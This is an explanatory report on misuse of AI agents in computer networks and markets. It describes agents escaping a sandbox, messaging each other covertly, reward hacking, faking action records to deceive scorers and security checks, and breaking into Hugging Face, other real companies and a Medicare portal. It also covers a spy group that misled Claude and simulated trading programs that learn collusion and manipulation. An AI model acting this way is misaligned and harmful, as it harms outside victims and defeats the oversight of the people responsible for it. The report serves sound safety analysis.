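# Preventing misuse of autonomous AI agents that act on information and financial systems

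## What AI agents are and how they reach networks and markets

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line, a payment card or a trading account. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot act on its own, so when it writes a request to fetch a web page or buy a share, the software around it carries out the request and feeds back the result. People now use agents to write programs, do research, shop and invest. The same tools also let an agent break into computers, mislead people or distort prices.

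*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from classical AI to generative AI to agents. Classical AI follows rules that a programmer wrote. Generative AI produces a text or an image when someone prompts it, and then stops. An agent goes on to split a task into parts, pick tools and check its intermediate results. Under the paper's definition, an agent must also form its own goals, learn as it goes and coordinate with other systems. This definition is demanding, and a system that only picks its own steps can already cause harm.

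### The loop

Every agent repeats the same cycle. A person supplies a goal, usually in plain words. The software passes the model this goal and an observation, which is the information gathered so far. The model chooses an action and writes it as a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the details the tool needs. An outside system executes the call and returns a result, which becomes part of the next observation. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the goal is met, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. In a common version called ReAct, short for "reason and act", the model writes out its reasoning before each call. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the same cycle with planning and a memory added.

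AI agents differ from the automated trading programs that firms have run for decades because nobody writes an agent's sequence of steps in advance. Oversight of the older programs rests on three assumptions, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that inspectors can read the program's written logic, that the firm's own books, which staff reconcile daily, hold the system's state, and that a tested version does the same thing on the same inputs until someone deliberately changes it. Agents violate all three assumptions because their written rationales can misstate why they acted, they carry memories from one session into later orders, and they may decide differently on identical inputs. The company that hosts the model can also update it, leaving the firm running a version it hasn't tested.

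Goals enter an agent through training as well as through instructions. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, actions that earn more reward become more likely. Ren and colleagues note that developers now tune language models directly on trading rewards. Aldridge and colleagues give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_{t}\right]$$

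Here π is the policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action. R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. In trading, the reward is typically the return divided by its volatility, R<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub>/σ<sub>t</sub>, so a gain counts for less when prices are swinging widely. Anything absent from R<sub>t</sub> has no weight, so the formula does not distinguish between profit from a good forecast and profit from a price the agent itself distorted. A goal like this, which scores one result and leaves out most of what people care about, is called a narrow objective.

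### One instruction, followed through

Suppose a saver's investment account holds $3,000 in company A and $7,000 in company B, and the saver tells an agent to rebalance it to 20% A and 80% B. Robinhood, a US brokerage for individual investors, gives customers nearly the same instruction as an example in its *Agentic Trading overview*. In Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), one of its executives mentioned rebalancing as one way customers use agents. The agent connects to the broker through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to outside services.

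The agent can easily calculate that it should sell $1,000 of A and buy $1,000 of B. To make these trades with the tools described in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, it has to go through several systems that the saver does not own.

| Stage of the loop | What the agent does | Outside system it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Takes in the instruction | The AI company's computers, where the model runs |
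| Observation | Looks up accounts, holdings and available cash | The broker's customer records |
| Observation | Fetches prices and checks that both shares are open to trading | The broker's market data |
| Choice of action | Works out the two orders | The AI company's computers again |
| Tool call | Simulates the orders and receives any warnings | The broker's order-review tool |
| Tool call | Places the sale, then the purchase | The broker's order system and, through it, the market |
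| Result | Checks whether the orders went through, and cancels or retries | The broker's order records |

Only placing and cancelling orders changes anything in the market, but the reading steps also carry risks. A connected agent can place trades in just one dedicated account, but it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers and order history. That data then goes to the AI company, outside the broker's security. If the saver had also asked for an opinion of company A, the agent might have read news and social media posts, which strangers write and sometimes falsify.

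The same loop can reach computer networks when the agent has different tools. An agent with a browser can fill in forms and log in to websites, and one with a command line can run programs and send requests to other machines. A single agent can also reach both networks and markets. Robinhood lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among its compatible platforms. These programming tools can run commands on a customer's own computer, so an agent on one of them can use a command line and a brokerage account at the same time.

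### Two kinds of harm, and the people behind an agent

Directed misuse is harm an agent does because a person told it to do something harmful, such as defrauding pensioners. Harm is undirected when an agent chooses harmful means to carry out a task nobody meant to be harmful, as when agents taking a security test in July 2026 broke into another company's systems. Directed misuse starts with a harmful request, which a model can refuse and a company can trace to a customer. When the harm is undirected, the request is innocent, so a defence has to catch the harmful step.

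Some cases fall between the two. For example, a stranger who plants a false headline to mislead agents intends the result but gives the agents no orders, and their owners have asked for nothing wrong.

A developer builds the model behind an agent, a deployer puts the agent into service, and a user gives it a task. For Robinhood's in-app agents, Robinhood is the deployer and the customer is the user. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, so those companies are the developers. The roles are less distinct when a customer connects an agent from elsewhere, because the customer then both puts the agent to work and sets its task, while Robinhood supplies the account and the tools.

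Robinhood's customers assume all risk for the orders their AI agents place. The company's page advertising the agents, *Put institutional power to work*, says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". A trading firm has nobody to pass this risk to. Ren and colleagues write that a firm deploying an agent is responsible for its decisions, and must be able to reconstruct afterwards what the agent knew and whether anyone had authorised the trade. Robinhood's terms divide losses between the broker and its customer, but offer nothing to a third person whose savings shrink because of what the agent did.

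### How orders move prices

An exchange keeps an order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset at each price. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares at $10.01 and 700 at $10.05. Someone who buys 100 shares pays $10.01 each and leaves the lowest offer unchanged. Someone who wants 1,000 at once must take both offers, paying about $10.04 on average, and the next buyer faces a higher price still. Large orders therefore move prices, especially in shares that few people trade. Traders also read the book for clues, since many offers to buy look like demand.

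Market manipulation is conduct that gives a false picture of an asset's supply, demand or value, usually for profit. One form is spreading a false story about a company. Another is spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, so that others misjudge supply or demand. This intent distinguishes spoofing from honest trading, in which traders often cancel orders as prices change. A single cancelled order looks the same in the exchange's records either way, so intent is hard to establish, especially when the trader is a program.

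Herding occurs when many traders take the same side because they follow one another, and it does not require deceit. Some sell, the price drops, and the drop prompts others to sell. Agents can produce the same pattern without watching each other. Wang and Saxena point out that many agents are based on the same few published designs, so they rely on the same models and read the same news, and a single shock can affect many of them together. Automated trading showed how quickly small reactions can build on each other well before language models existed. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and nearly $1 trillion of value briefly disappeared.

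### How far agents are in use

Robinhood has published the clearest numbers on individual investors' use of agents. On 27 May, it opened its platform to customers' own agents for trading shares and making credit card purchases (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, including price look-ups as well as orders. A month later, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors on an earnings call that these accounts held over $250 million, according to 金融界's Chinese-language transcript, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

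The accounts still hold little money, about $1,700 each on average. Together they make up roughly 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep with Robinhood, which is too little to move the share price of a large company. Thinly traded shares are more exposed, and Wang and Saxena think a group of compromised agents could do harm there with small orders. Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, said on an earnings call that usage was accelerating, but he has an incentive to say so.

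Robinhood is also loosening supervision of trading agents. Customers who connect an outside agent can already let it trade without asking them. Agents inside the app need the customer's approval for each trade by default, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reported on 1 October that customers would soon be able to turn this requirement off. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which turns an instruction into a standing order that the agent carries out around the clock.

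Professional firms appear to be more careful. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational work such as research. She drew on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, and warned that this could change quickly. By November, Ren and colleagues were describing agents that size positions and place orders, some with real money, but they did not say how many firms were involved. Breeden described a similar stage in shopping, where agents mostly recommended products and people still paid.

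Breeden's most immediate worry was how quickly agents were learning to find weaknesses in software and chain them together. The length of the software tasks that the newest models could finish was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024, and she thought the pace might have increased again since. She also doubted that a person could stay in the loop for everything agents do. Her doubt seems reasonable, given 200 tool uses a day for one small account.

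### Where prevention can act

Prevention can act inside the agent, around it, or through the law. Inside the agent, a developer can shape the model's training and goal, for example by training it to refuse fraud or by adding a penalty for breaking rules to its reward. The agent carries this training into every situation, including ones nobody planned for. But its effect depends on the model judging each situation correctly, and a model that misreads the facts or accepts a false headline may cause harm while following its training.

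Controls around the agent do not depend on its judgement, which is why Wang and Saxena urge deployers to enforce loss limits outside the model. One such control is Robinhood's dedicated account, where the agent can spend only the money that the customer has moved there. Others include the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems; the pre-trade check, which can reject an order before it reaches the market; and the kill switch, which stops an agent without its cooperation. These controls cover only some risks. A dedicated account caps what the customer can lose, but it does not stop the agent from placing a deceptive order within the cap or restrict what the agent does with a command line.

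The law applies to people and companies. European regulation, for example, already requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, and Breeden has raised the idea of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI. Computer-misuse statutes, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, mostly apply after the damage is done. They also depend on what the defendant intended, knew or recklessly risked. A saver whose agent did something unlawful while pursuing an 80/20 split may have intended only to reach that split.

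## How agents pursuing set tasks broke into other organisations' systems

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. The agents were working on tasks the companies had set them, mostly security tests, and nobody had asked them to attack those organisations. The cases are therefore the best public evidence on undirected harm.

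### Why a score can lead to a break-in

A narrow objective scores only the result, regardless of how the agent achieves it. Suppose an agent has to retrieve a file and the normal method doesn't work. Giving up scores nothing, while using a stranger's password might score full marks. An agent trained on such scores has no reason to prefer giving up unless something blocks the use of the password or makes its expected score worse. An instruction, a penalty in training or a technical barrier might do that.

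A model is reward hacking when it earns its reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI gave two examples from training in its August technical report on the Hugging Face incident. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing inputs on a hidden copy. It found a way into the place where OpenAI kept the copy and pasted the original software into its answer. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site that had no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI points out that people often want agents to find shortcuts, so it is hard to tell acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

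Impossible tasks make the problem worse because the intended method can never earn any reward. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach, though OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent looked for alternatives for a long time, then tried and failed to get around the controls that kept it off the internet.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

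Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks requires the agent to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and relied on a sandbox to contain them. It also let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow.

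From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. About 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at hard tasks and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. The agents were mostly stuck. OpenAI said no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks,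 and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those.

The agents escaped the sandbox and reached the internet, where some Hugging Face users had left their login credentials exposed. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face first reported tens of thousands of automated actions, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives a narrower count of about 17,600 recovered actions.

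#### What the agents were after

After reading the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task within hours of starting to exchange messages. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to go through their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

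The agents' motives varied. Of the 100 agents METR examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, but 89 had also hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions, but METR's account fits the timing better because the agents already had their flags when the attack began.

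The instructions restricted each agent to the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

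The agents seem to have treated the rule mostly as a condition for getting a good score and put their effort into appearing to meet it, so missing rules alone don't explain the break-in. Agents occasionally held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked its peers whether to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and a peer vetoed this as social engineering (deceiving a person to get into a system). But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

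#### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

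OpenAI therefore did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, someone had already alerted the FBI by then.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of these runs. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

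The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look.

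| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in every run that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published booby-trapped software that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials from one victim, a security company, to go further | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation |
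| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7 came across its victim, a real company, because the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 had better reason to be confused, but it also ignored more evidence. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged the environment. To publish the software, it needed an account, which required an email address, and getting an email address seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't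 require one. Anthropic accepts that a human tester who had to do all this would probably have realised that it was no longer an exercise.

The research model, the newest of the three, behaved most encouragingly, although it stopped only after breaking in. Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. The models faced different situations, and two of them faced theirs only once.

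Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three the next day and contacted the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

### The Medicare portal

The third case began with an ordinary research task rather than a security test. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. However, the agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

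Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency in charge, that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

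Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the data consisted of aggregated statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). A government taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the breach itself. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. Even then, it emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff opened the message the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Ax Sharma, head of research at the firm Manifold Security,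 told Coker that if one of the best-resourced AI labs can't see its own agent attacking another organisation, companies that use agents should assume they can't either unless they monitor the agents as they run.

### Misaligned agents or human error

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that the people responsible for it did not intend. Anthropic believes its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned, but attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

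There is plenty of evidence of human error. Both companies removed safeguards that they say would have flagged or blocked the behaviour, and Anthropic gave its models false information about where they were. OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Its incident response leaders had not understood why the messages between agents mattered.

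The best evidence for this reading comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards to measure how often a model attacked off-limits systems during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI tested the model first with the sparse instructions it uses for research models, then with the software and instructions from its programming product, Codex. In preliminary tests, the Codex set-up cut the rate of attacks by a factor of more than 100. If software and instructions make that much difference, the people who choose them bear much of the responsibility.

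But human error does not easily explain the agents' own reasoning. METR found that the agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended, and it saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked entries, all of them small tests that the investigators could easily spot. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and automated security checks, and rarely showed any interest in hiding from people.

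OpenAI's review of its training supports the same conclusion. Cheating and probing off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, and training sometimes rewarded both. Such behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests, in the spreadsheet task in May and the search for Medicare data in June. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), called the incident "a major warning shot".

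The agents were able to reach other organisations largely because of human error, but misalignment better explains why so many of them kept going. The balance between these causes differs from case to case. Anthropic's models were told to attack and assured that nothing was real, so the set-up was mostly at fault, although Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. OpenAI's agents had a rule against what they did. The Medicare agent was not told to attack anything, so it is difficult to blame the task.

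Investigators still need to establish how far training caused the behaviour. METR has called for independent inquiries into whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's fixes would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR's own investigation did not cover these questions, so the evidence on training comes from OpenAI alone. That evidence is credible because it reflects badly on the company, but the hundredfold improvement deserves more caution because it reflects well on a product that OpenAI sells. METR's investigation was also limited because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, and because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the material.

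Correcting the test is enough if a faulty test led the agent to break in. But if training has taught agents to look for ways around barriers, a company also has to change the training and limit what agents can access, assuming they will probe those limits.

### A break-in that someone ordered

Agents have also broken into systems because people directed them to. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions.

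Anthropic closed the spies' accounts, but closing an account would have achieved nothing in the Medicare case, because the user was OpenAI's own research team and the request was harmless.

In both kinds of harm, the models acted on false beliefs about their situation. The spies got Claude to cooperate by presenting their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic accidentally misled its models in a similar way by telling them that its tests were offline. A model trained to attack only when it has permission is still dangerous if it wrongly believes it has permission.

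### Agents in ordinary service

These cases don't show how often agents break into systems in everyday use. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but all of those runs were cybersecurity tests, where the goal is usually to attack a computer. That rate can't be applied to an agent that books flights or rebalances savings. The models also lacked the safeguards that customers get, and the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

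The Hugging Face agents also worked in unusual conditions, since few customers run an agent for days on an impossible problem alongside hundreds of similar agents. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and more room to reason were more likely to take part in the exchange of messages and the attack. But customers do give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, because links break and websites refuse access. Agents that run around the clock will meet such obstacles more often.

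OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that ordinary safeguards help a great deal, but the remaining risk may not be small. If one run in ten attacked a forbidden system under test conditions, a hundredfold cut would leave one in a thousand, which is still a lot for a product with millions of users.

The lack of similar reports from ordinary use is only mildly reassuring. The developers discovered Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare breach by searching their own records, in some cases months later, and the victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. A business that uses an agent may keep fewer records than a laboratory and have nobody to search them.

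## How trading programs learn to collude and manipulate prices

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login credentials, which was clearly not ordinary work. A trading program can harm other investors less visibly, because each of its orders may look normal while the pattern of orders distorts the price. Researchers have studied such patterns almost entirely in simulated markets. The economist Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that real market data are little help because outsiders can't see which traders use which algorithms. Most of the simulated programs are far simpler than a language model, which makes it easier to trace how their behaviour develops.

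### One update in Q-learning

Q-learning is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the profit that the action will bring in that situation, both immediately and later. After each trade, the program updates a single cell:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

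R is the profit from the trade, and γ is again the discount factor. The final term is the highest Q-value in the row for the next situation, s′, where a′ stands for the actions available there. The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the new result gets relative to the old estimate.

Suppose a cell holds 10. The program takes the action and makes a profit of 1, and the best action in the next situation has a Q-value of 20. With a discount factor of 0.95, that future value is worth 19 now, so the whole result is worth 1 + 19 = 20. A learning rate of 0.1 then gives a new value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. A second result worth 20 would raise the value to 11.9, and further repeats would bring it closer to 20.

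The program mostly picks the action with the highest value in the current row. Sometimes it picks one at random instead, so that it also gathers results for actions that look poor. These random picks become rarer as training goes on.

Nothing in the update represents the law, and because the objective is narrow, profit from a distorted price counts in full. The table has no entry for other investors' losses or for whether an order misleads anyone.

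The calculation also has no term for the purpose of a trade. The program can assign a high value to an order that loses money now if profitable situations tend to follow it, so its trading can come to resemble a scheme that nobody wrote into it. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward, R, as the computer scientist David Byrd has done for spoofing, but the program then weighs that penalty against profit like any other loss.

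### Two programs in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs into a simulated market to see whether they would compete. Each round has a new asset that expires at the end of the round, much like an option on its last day. Two programs know what the asset will pay out. They trade alongside three other participants:

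- Noise traders buy and sell at random, as people do when they need cash or follow a rumour.
- Routine investors ignore news about the asset and buy more of it the further its price falls below the long-run average. They stand for pension funds that hedge risks and for individuals who trade on price charts.
- A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders but not who placed them.

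The programs cannot communicate or see each other's orders. Each one bases its orders on the last round's price, the last round's payout and the current payout. The simulation allows 31 prices, 10 payouts and 15 order sizes, so each program's table has 46,500 cells.

Informed traders earn more if they all limit their buying, because buying pushes up the price they pay. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and every share bought raises the price by $1.

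| Shares bought | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Both buy 3 | $18 | $18 |
| First buys 4, second buys 3 | $20 | $15 |

Competing traders end up buying four each, since neither can do better by changing alone. A cartel would agree on three each, but each member would then be tempted to cheat. Dou and colleagues score collusion from 0, for competitive profits, to 1, for the profits of a perfect cartel. In this example, a profit of $17.50 each would score 0.75.

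The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each set of market conditions and continued each run until neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds. With little noise trading, the programs scored about 0.75 on average and earned about 10% more than competing traders would have.

#### Price triggers at low noise

Early in training, while both programs trade mostly at random, large orders are the most profitable. Both programs then favour large orders and worsen the price for each other, so the Q-values of large orders gradually fall. After many rounds, small orders have higher Q-values than large ones when the last price move was moderate. Small orders keep the next price move moderate too, so the same situation recurs and their Q-values rise further. After a big price move, however, large orders still have the highest Q-values.

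The programs therefore hold back until the price moves too far, trade heavily for a round or two, and then hold back again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Human traders might use it as a threat, where heavy trading punishes anyone who stops holding back, but the programs get the same result from two sets of rows in a table.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected outside order to markets that had settled. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's typical order did not change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similar bouts of heavy trading, as one would expect from a threshold. The researchers then stopped giving the programs the last price, and the collusion score dropped to zero. This second test is more convincing because it shows that the programs were coordinating through the public price.

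#### Learning bias at high noise

When random orders mostly determine the price, a program can infer little from it about what the other program did, so price triggers stop working. The programs still earned more than competing traders would, because of a flaw in how they learn.

Suppose a program's estimated value is 10 for a large order and 8 for a small one. It places the large order, random buying moves the price against it, and the result is −40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the large order falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. The program now chooses the small order and will try the large one again only on a rare random pick. A lucky result of 60 would have raised the estimate to 15, but the program would then have repeated the order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Noise affects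 large orders most, so both programs abandon them and end up trading as cautiously as a cartel.

Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the learning-bias route "artificial stupidity". To tell them apart, they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. At low noise, both programs traded heavily in the next round, which left both worse off. At high noise, the other program did not react, even though the first had just cost it money.

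Collusion is weakest at intermediate noise, where Goldstein describes it as absent and the working paper describes it as reduced. Price triggers also require many routine investors. With too few, the market maker focuses on estimating the asset's true value, and informed traders have to trade so cautiously that prices reveal too little about their orders. The programs then collude through learning bias at any noise level.

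#### Who pays

At low noise, each program made an average profit of about 54, and the routine investors lost about 108 between them. At high noise, the routine investors lost 88 and the noise traders 20. Most of these losses would have happened without collusion, because informed traders profit from uninformed ones even when they compete with each other. A 10% increase in profit accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

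Collusion also made prices reflect the asset's true value less accurately and made it harder for investors to trade without moving prices. When Dou and colleagues tested markets with up to nine programs, the collusion score at low noise fell as the number of programs rose from four. If real markets behave similarly, those where only two or three firms have an information advantage are the most exposed to collusion.

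### Pushing a price up and down

The colluding programs traded too little on their information. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same three economists, describes programs that traded too much. These programs have a planning module, which predicts how an action now will change the situations that follow, whereas basic Q-learning only reacts to past results.

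The simulated market in this study includes feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. When the asset's real value rose, the planning programs bought together and pushed the price above that value. They later sold together and profited at the expense of the feedback traders who had bought as the price rose. In his slides on the research, Goldstein (2026) compares the final fall in price to a crash.

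Economists would expect such a scheme to be harder to sustain than simple restraint. Once a bubble is large, each participant gains by selling before the others, and if someone spoils the bubble early, the rest have no good way to punish that trader. The programs settled on the scheme anyway, without communicating, when feedback trading was strong. The risk is therefore lower in markets where few other investors chase rising prices.

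#### One program on its own

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether a single program, acting alone and learning by trial and error, finds profitable manipulation more effectively than a conventional statistical method. The conventional method started with the correct equations for the market but had to estimate the numbers in them from data, while the program started with no equations.

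The researchers designed a simulated market in which manipulation could be profitable. They required each trader to start and finish with no holdings, so that it could profit only from its own effect on the price. The program learned from 500 practice sessions, while the conventional method learned from either 500 or 5,000 sample trades. The researchers then tested both in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of volatility.

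| Volatility | Learning program | Conventional method, 500 samples | Conventional method, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No reliable profit | Average loss | Average loss |
| Intermediate | Reliable profit | Average loss | Smaller profit than the program |
| Low | Reliable profit | Average loss | Larger profit than the program |

Learning therefore succeeded at low and intermediate volatility. Only the high level came from real data, on Microsoft's shares in 2018, and the other two were less than a fifth as high. At the realistic level, even a method with complete information about the market made no reliable profit, because random price moves were much larger than the effect of its own orders. The danger seems greatest in unusually calm markets, or where one trader's orders are large compared with everyone else's.

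The researchers note that their reward favoured one side of the market at each step, so the program did not have to discover the whole pattern from profit alone. Still, it had more to learn than the program in a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, who defined spoofing in advance and left the program to learn when spoofing was profitable. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that a program can find existing opportunities for manipulation, and may need less data to do so than a conventional method.

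### From simulations to real markets

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people. People may act differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two". This is true of a Q-learning program, whose table doesn't record whether it is being tested. But the simulation may differ from a real market in ways that change the result.

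One difference is time. The programs in the collusion study took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years. High-frequency firms trade much faster, but market conditions would still have to stay broadly the same throughout.

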